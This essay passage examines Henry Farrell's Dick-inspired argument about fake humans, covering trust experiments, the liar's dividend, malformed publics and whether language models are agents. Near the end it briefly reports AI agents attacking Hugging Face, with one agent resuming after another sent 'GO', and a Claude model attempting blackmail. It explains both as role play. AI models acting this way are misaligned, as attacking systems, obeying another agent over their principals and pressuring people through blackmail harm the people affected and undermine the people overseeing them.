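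People were calling each other bots before language models could write well. In *Bot Anxiety* (The New Atlantis, 2021), Kent Anhari recalls that American progressives used the word for right-wing users they took for Kremlin agitators. The online right preferred "NPC", a video game character that the computer controls. Both insults mean that the other person has no thoughts of their own, and Anhari admits that the charge fits most of us a little. The person they describe is much closer to Dick's android, a person who has become predictable, than to Farrell's bots. The insults are weak evidence of general distrust, though, because people mostly aimed them at their opponents.

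### The Replicant Effect

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to Farrell's claim about distrust. Americans read the profiles of Airbnb hosts and said how far they would trust each host. People had written all of the profiles, so any loss of trust came from what readers believed about who or what wrote them. The researchers named their main finding the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner*, the film based on a Dick novel.

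In the first study, half of the 389 readers believed that the hosts had written their own profiles, and half believed that an AI system had written all of them. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.6 out of 100, so believing that every profile was machine-written didn't lower the hosts' average rating.

In the second study, the researchers told a new group that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly readers suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Distrust could also cause suspicion, because a reader who dislikes a host may decide that the profile sounds fake.

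The third study dealt with this problem. Jakesch and colleagues first had 80 people rate 100 profiles, then chose the 15 that seemed most machine-like and the 15 that seemed most human. They randomly assigned 208 new readers to four groups. The averages below are calculated from their published regression.

| What readers believed or did | Trust in human-like profiles | Trust in machine-like profiles |
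|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and readers had to guess which | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Machine-like profiles lost about 3 to 5 points relative to human-like ones when people believed they were reading a mix of human and machine writing. The effect was smallest when the profiles had no labels, so uncertainty about the source does not seem to have caused it.

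This is the closest laboratory match to Farrell's argument because readers believed some profiles were fake, could not be sure which, and lost trust in real people even though none of the profiles were fake. But they did not lose significant trust in hosts whose profiles seemed human, and in the first two mixed groups average trust across all profiles hardly changed. It fell by more than 2 points only among readers who had to guess. Those readers may be the best model of a suspicious person online, who wonders about every profile, but even their loss of trust was small. The readers were also rating imaginary stays, without having to book a room.

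Two of the same researchers have since found something similar with video. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested AI retouching, replaced backgrounds and avatars in two experiments with 2,000 people. These tools made viewers trust the speakers less and feel less confident in their own judgements. The loss of confidence is closer to what Farrell had in mind, since people who doubt their own judgement may not know whom to believe. The experiments did not repeat the earlier test with mixed profiles.

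### Calling a true story fake

If people know that fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain from doing this, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a politician caught in a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or saying nothing. The tactic worked with voters of different parties.

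This is doubt about true reports, which Farrell's claim requires and the Replicant Effect only partly shows. But Schiff and colleagues proposed that the lie might work either by making voters unsure what is true or by giving the politician's supporters a reason to rally against the other side. Only the first is existential distrust, because supporters who rally know whom to believe.

Falsely calling evidence fake also has limits as a defence. Schiff and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were less willing to believe a politician who dismissed a video as a deepfake than one who denied a written report. Video generators have improved a lot since then, so people may now be more willing to believe the deepfake claim. In another experiment by Schiff's group, a fact-check could cancel what the politician gained by lying. Voters who change their minds after a fact-check still trust the fact-checkers,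 so they are not in the condition Farrell described.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested how doubt affects people's habits as well as their opinions. They worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. Some readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated, while the others had to say where real photographs had been taken.

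Readers got 28 percent of the answers right on the AI quiz, only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Afterwards they were about 0.3 standard deviations more worried about misinformation than the other group. They also trusted every outlet on the list a little less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcasters and TikTok. This is a better example of general distrust than the Airbnb profiles, because the doubt spread to outlets that had faked nothing.

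The drop in trust was tiny, however. It was 0.1 standard deviations in the working paper and 0.05 in Campante and colleagues' July 2026 slides. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 from 2.9.

Readers who had taken the AI quiz also visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often than the others over the next three days. The extra visits faded after about a week, but five months later about a third fewer of the quiz-takers had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues' explanation is that if fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter some of them out, its advantage over other sources grows even as it gets worse, so readers can reasonably need it more while trusting it less.

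These readers did know where to turn, which counts against existential distrust. But most were paying subscribers who already trusted the paper almost completely, and light readers did not visit more often, so the experiment doesn't show what someone with no trusted newspaper would do. The effect on attitudes may also be short-lived, because a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust.

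### Why surveys and sceptics do not settle it

Oxford's Reuters Institute and the Pew Research Center regularly survey people's trust in the news, but even a clear fall since 2022 would not show that AI had caused it. ChatGPT became available in most countries at about the same time, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. Elections, wars and politicians who attack journalists also affect trust. Farrell described conservatives who dismissed conventional news as propaganda almost five years before ChatGPT came out. The surveys might still limit how broadly his claim applies. If trust held steady while machine-written text spread, that would be hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

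Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, and Simon and Altay defended much the same position in 2025. They argue that most people get their news from familiar outlets and see little misinformation. The minority who want it could already find plenty, so making it easier to produce need not mean that anyone consumes more. The Russian tweets of 2016 fit this account well, since a few strong partisans saw most of them.

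Mercier has also written about democracy with Farrell, and they disagree less than they seem to. The sceptics mainly ask whether fakes make people believe false things, while Farrell claims that people stop believing true ones. *Echoes of Doubt* accepts that people see less misinformation than commonly assumed, but says they worry about it a good deal, which may itself damage trust in democratic institutions. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz fits Farrell and Schneier's earlier warning about raising the alarm, since it lowered trust in news without deceiving readers about any event.

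## How Farrell changed his account after language models

By January 2025, Farrell agreed with the sceptics that misinformed individuals were not the main problem. He had also started writing about language models, which he explained with another scene from Dick.

### From decay to sameness

The hero of *Time Out of Joint* lives in an idealised 1950s town, an illusion meant to keep him predicting missile strikes. As the illusion fails, a soft-drink stand disappears and leaves behind a sheet of paper with the words "soft drink stand" on it. Farrell used the scene to explain the ideas of Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. In her view, a language model has only the paper. It learns which words go together but cannot go and look at the stand.

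Gopnik and her colleagues studied how models and children would draw a circle without a compass. When offered a ruler or a teapot, models tended to choose the ruler, because "ruler" is closer to "compass" in the text they learned from, while children chose the teapot because it is round. Gopnik concluded that models are good at imitating but cannot innovate. Farrell added that a model cannot discover anything that its training text does not at least imply.

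On this account, a model that makes things up isn't lying, because it does the same thing when it gets the answer right. Farrell compared its errors to static on a telephone line. Unlike the bots at Ashley Madison, these errors are not part of a fraud.

Farrell had meant to use another of Dick's ideas, the "gubbish" of *Martian Time-Slip*, in which matter and meaning rot into something that only looks alive. It seemed to suit a finding in *Nature* that language models produce more and more disjointed text if they learn from the output of other models. He dropped the idea in the autumn of 2024, in *After software eats the world, what comes out the other end?*, because the finding concerned only models and left out the people who read their output. He now feared sameness more than decay, and turned to the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which the actor crawls into his own head and finds a restaurant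 where everybody is John Malkovich.

Farrell had just tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns a document into a podcast with two artificial hosts. He could not tell that the voices were fake, but they got his newsletter badly wrong, each time replacing an unusual claim with a common one. For example, he had argued that replacing sanctions with tariffs would be a disaster, and the hosts presented this as an argument for making the change, because sanctions hurt ordinary citizens.

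One five-minute podcast about the author's own writing is not much evidence. Farrell argues more convincingly that models represent common patterns better than rare ones, so they fill gaps with whatever is most usual. The experienced readers who recognised machine-written articles by their overused words also suggest that model outputs resemble one another. But the Malkovich comparison is about people. Confirming it would require evidence that people talk and write more alike even without a model's help, and Farrell offered no measurements of that.

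He was less certain by March 2025. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) left open whether models would make culture more uniform or break it up. They suggested that designers could set models with different perspectives to argue with one another. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, Farrell, Gopnik and Evans say the research that might settle the question has since become harder to do, because the Trump administration has cut funding for social science and many social scientists have left for AI companies.

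A few weeks after giving up gubbish, Farrell reprinted his 2018 essay. He wrote in *The PKD Dystopia* that he would now have much more to say about language models, but that the argument "still holds", perhaps better than before. The essay is hard to reconcile with the Malkovich post. The essay describes a shared reality breaking into many private ones, while the post describes everything drifting towards the middle. Both could happen if people came to sound alike while disagreeing about the facts, but Farrell did not say whether he expected this.

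### Malformed publics

In *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, Farrell (2025) argued that social media most damages people's understanding of what other people think. Nobody can directly observe what a whole country wants, so everyone relies on elections, polls and social media to find out. Farrell uses "public" to mean a group of people who see themselves as sharing a problem, together with the means by which they learn one another's views. If those means distort the views, the public is malformed, even if its members are well informed about everything else.

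He took his main example from an article in *Logic* magazine about internet pornography. Many people watch it and very few pay, so companies make what paying viewers like, which includes a lot of incest and choking. Everyone else, including teenagers, then gets a false idea of what other people want from sex, and some act on it.

Farrell thought that politics works in a similar way, because people adjust what they say to what they think their side believes. When Republicans told pollsters that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim, many were partly showing which side they were on, and did not believe it in the way they believed ordinary facts. Other Republicans then learned from the published poll what their side was supposed to think.

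Unlike flooding, this kind of damage can leave citizens confident but wrong about what others think. It also doesn't require bots. Citizens' picture of public opinion would be distorted even if every account on X (formerly Twitter) belonged to a real person, so fake humans are no longer central to Farrell's argument.

Farrell still drew on Dick's fiction. In *Ubik*, the characters find their world repeatedly pulled back into the mind of Jory, a predatory teenager. Farrell compared this to X under its owner, Elon Musk, who posts incessantly and has an algorithm that favours his posts. Farrell wrote that within two weeks Musk had used X to derail a budget resolution in Congress, turn British politics towards a two-decade-old scandal and promote the far-right AfD in Germany.

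The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who often writes with Farrell, replied in *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025) that the distortion would exist without Musk. A few users write most of the posts, and a few users have most of the followers. How often people see someone's posts depends on the number of posts multiplied by the number of followers. If an ordinary user posts once a day to 100 followers and a heavy user posts 50 times a day to 20,000, the heavy user's posts could appear in feeds a million times a day, 10,000 times as often as the ordinary user's.

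Shalizi also gave the general rule. Suppose the share of users with more than *x* posts falls off as *x*<sup>−α</sup>, the share with more than *x* followers falls off as *x*<sup>−β</sup>, and the two counts are independent. The share with more than *x* appearances then falls off at the slower of the two rates, so attention is at least as unequal as the more unequal of posts and followers. He added that people who post that much tend to be obsessed with unusual things, so everyone else sees a public made up largely of the obsessions of a few odd people. He thought an old-fashioned mailing list would be enough to produce this effect.

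If Shalizi is right, Jory is a poor guide to the problem, because getting rid of him would not fix it. Musk may still make matters much worse, since he can change the algorithm and an ordinary obsessive can't.

The idea of malformed publics fits the evidence on Russian tweets better than a theory of mass persuasion does, because it does not require anyone to change their mind about an issue. But Farrell told his readers to be sceptical of it, and he gave examples rather than a test. Researchers could test it by asking people how many of their fellow citizens hold a certain view, then checking whether heavy social media users guess less accurately than similar people who rarely use it.

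Fake humans could still do a lot of damage by answering opinion polls, without persuading or even meeting anyone. A language model that can argue with strangers on Reddit can presumably fill in a questionnaire. If 1,000 real people answer an online poll, 480 might favour a measure and 520 oppose it. Someone then adds 50 programs that pass for people and all answer in favour. The poll now shows 530 in favour out of 1,050, a majority of 50.5 percent, although fewer than 5 percent of the respondents are fake.

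### Whether a model is a fake human

Farrell and colleagues called the debate over whether models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They classed models as cultural technologies, which let people use what others have learned, as writing and libraries do. They also classed them as social technologies, which are systematic ways of organising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies. A model condenses a mass of text, much as a price condenses a mass of facts about who wants what and how hard it is to make. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training text.

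Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026) and called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If that is right, "fake human" is an odd name for a language model.

Farrell dealt with part of this problem in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*. He drew on Albert Lord, who in the 1930s helped record Yugoslav singers performing epics many hours long. The singers built each song from stock phrases and scenes as they performed, rather than reciting from memory, and stretched or cut it to suit the audience. Farrell argued that a model resembles the stock of phrases and scenes, without a singer. He accepted that models can "fool people into treating them as human", but insisted that they are not human.

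So "fake human" can still describe how people encounter a model. Farrell and colleagues called chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit, characters whom listeners know to be invented. But the users of r/changemyview did not know that the trauma counsellor was invented. The researchers had supplied that persona, just as Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person. In these cases the character is the fake human, and a person chose to pass it off as real. The same is true of the Ashley Madison bots, so Farrell's 2018 term still applies if it refers to what people do with a program.

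### Discoveries and agents

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof was not in any text the model had learned from. Taken at face value, this refutes the view that models can imitate but not innovate.

Farrell's qualifier "at least by implication" protects his claim only by making it empty. Every theorem is in some sense implied by axioms that any textbook contains. If that means the training text already contains the solution to an unsolved problem, then human mathematicians never discover anything either.

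Shalizi and Farrell (2026) offered a better defence in October in the *Economist* article *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They borrowed the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is living thought, and intellect, which is knowledge stored in writing. A mathematician can get a new idea by combining other people's insights from distant rooms of the "house of intellect". They argued that AI agents do this too. The model proposes a combination, a program called Lean checks whether the proof holds, and the model uses the result in its next attempt.

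They cited the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who wants his colleagues to take pride in such results. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) pointed out that Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced a related result the day before OpenAI, gave considerable credit to the ideas of two earlier mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen saw this as support for his view that models are compressed human ingenuity. It shows that the model's work drew on human ideas, but Buckmaster's own work drew on the same ones. If combining other people's ideas counts as innovation for Buckmaster, it should also count for a model.

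The reply also gives up part of Gopnik's original argument, which was that models cannot try things out and see what works. An agent with Lean can do that, at least in mathematics. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Collins accepts that computers can discover things nobody knew when they work in a closed space with fixed rules or clean data. He denies that this extends to frontier science, where people first have to agree on what counts as data. This limit is more defensible than Farrell's early one, but it rules out much less, since much useful science starts from data that people have already agreed on.

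Campante (2026), who helped run the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, asked in Farrell's newsletter what use a proof is if no human can understand it. His article, *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argued that experts who can work out what the AI has done may become more valuable, much as a trusted newspaper may when fakes are common. He may be right about the experts, but a proof is still a discovery even if people struggle to follow it.

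Agents are harder for Farrell to explain than proofs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shalizi and Farrell describe one that had apparently stopped after recognising what it was taking part in. It rejoined when another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. They explain this as role play. Models learn from every kind of story, so a message can switch an agent from a story about a helpful assistant to one about a raid. They note that when Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail people, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive.

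This may well be how it happens, but explaining why something acts doesn't show that it isn't an agent. The 2025 article itself said that intelligent agents can act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. The agents at Hugging Face clearly acted on the world and responded to the results. Even the chatty social media agents that Underwood describes in *The marionette theater of AI* make plans and take notes to help them remember people, though they sometimes forget to take them. It is less clear whether any of these agents sets new goals of its own.

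Farrell and colleagues had made two claims. The first was that existing systems were very far from these abilities, though future ones might have them. This factual claim about 2025 has held up poorly. The second was that models are the wrong kind of thing to be agents and that making them bigger would not help. Shalizi and Farrell can still defend this for a bare model, which does nothing until someone prompts it, but not easily for a model that issues commands to other programs and reads the results. Their October article describes AI that "starts to act upon the world".

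Their best reply is probably that we don't have to choose between calling a model a social technology and calling it an agent. A bureaucracy is a social technology, and it can take away someone's house without having a mind. We can ask whom it serves and who can stop it without settling whether it is "really" an agent. This reply keeps the most useful part of Farrell's account, but it implies that calling a model an agent is not a category error.

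### The Financial Times essay

Farrell returned to Dick in August 2026, in the essay he wrote with Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Farrell and Wang contrast the science fiction that Silicon Valley likes to quote, which is full of human expansion to the stars, with Dick's deranged billionaires and hallucinated worlds. Their main example is *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*, in which a tycoon sells a drug that takes people into worlds that revolve around him. They find modern versions of these worlds in Musk's plans for Mars, Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, and Donald Trump's insistence that he won the 2020 election.

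Farrell's account now includes more than machines that people mistake for humans. According to the essay, Mark Zuckerberg is working on an AI version of himself to talk to Meta's employees. It would be a fake human in a sense, but presumably it wouldn't fool anyone, because the employees would know it was an AI.

Farrell has also changed whom Jory represents. In 2018, he imagined Dick inventing a president who was half Jory. In January 2025, he used Jory to describe Musk, and in the new essay he uses Jory to describe Trump, who fills Americans' news and social media feeds. Such a flexible comparison is good for describing people who crave attention, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that it is wrong.

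Farrell and Wang make the essay's most important change to the 2018 argument in two sentences. They mention people who mistake chatbots for friends, boyfriends and girlfriends, and then add, "Maybe they don't want to know better." The men on Ashley Madison wanted real women and would have been angry to learn they were talking to bots. Someone who wants a chatbot's company and knows what it is has not been deceived, and a better Voight-Kampff test would not help them. They don't suffer from existential distrust either, and are more likely to trust too much. Farrell and Wang give no evidence of how many users are like this. If many are, they would be closer than any bot to Dick's fake humans, who are people changed by fake worlds.

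Farrell and Wang are also more hopeful than Farrell was in 2018. They argue that technology can be an ally, and cite *Vulcan's Hammer*, in which a computer becomes conscious and works with people to keep its successor from being built. They want people to start from small, solid relationships and build upwards. They thus restore Dick's faith that people can resist fakes, which the 2018 essay left out.

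Farrell and Wang's advice on how to resist is less convincing. They write that Trump and Musk often lose their hypnotic power "if people decline to be entranced", but Farrell's own theory of malformed publics suggests otherwise. Someone who stops paying attention to Musk still has to live among people who haven't, and can't easily see how many others have stopped too. Farrell and Wang also quote Dick's definition of reality as whatever doesn't go away when you stop believing in it, which includes Musk's ownership of X.
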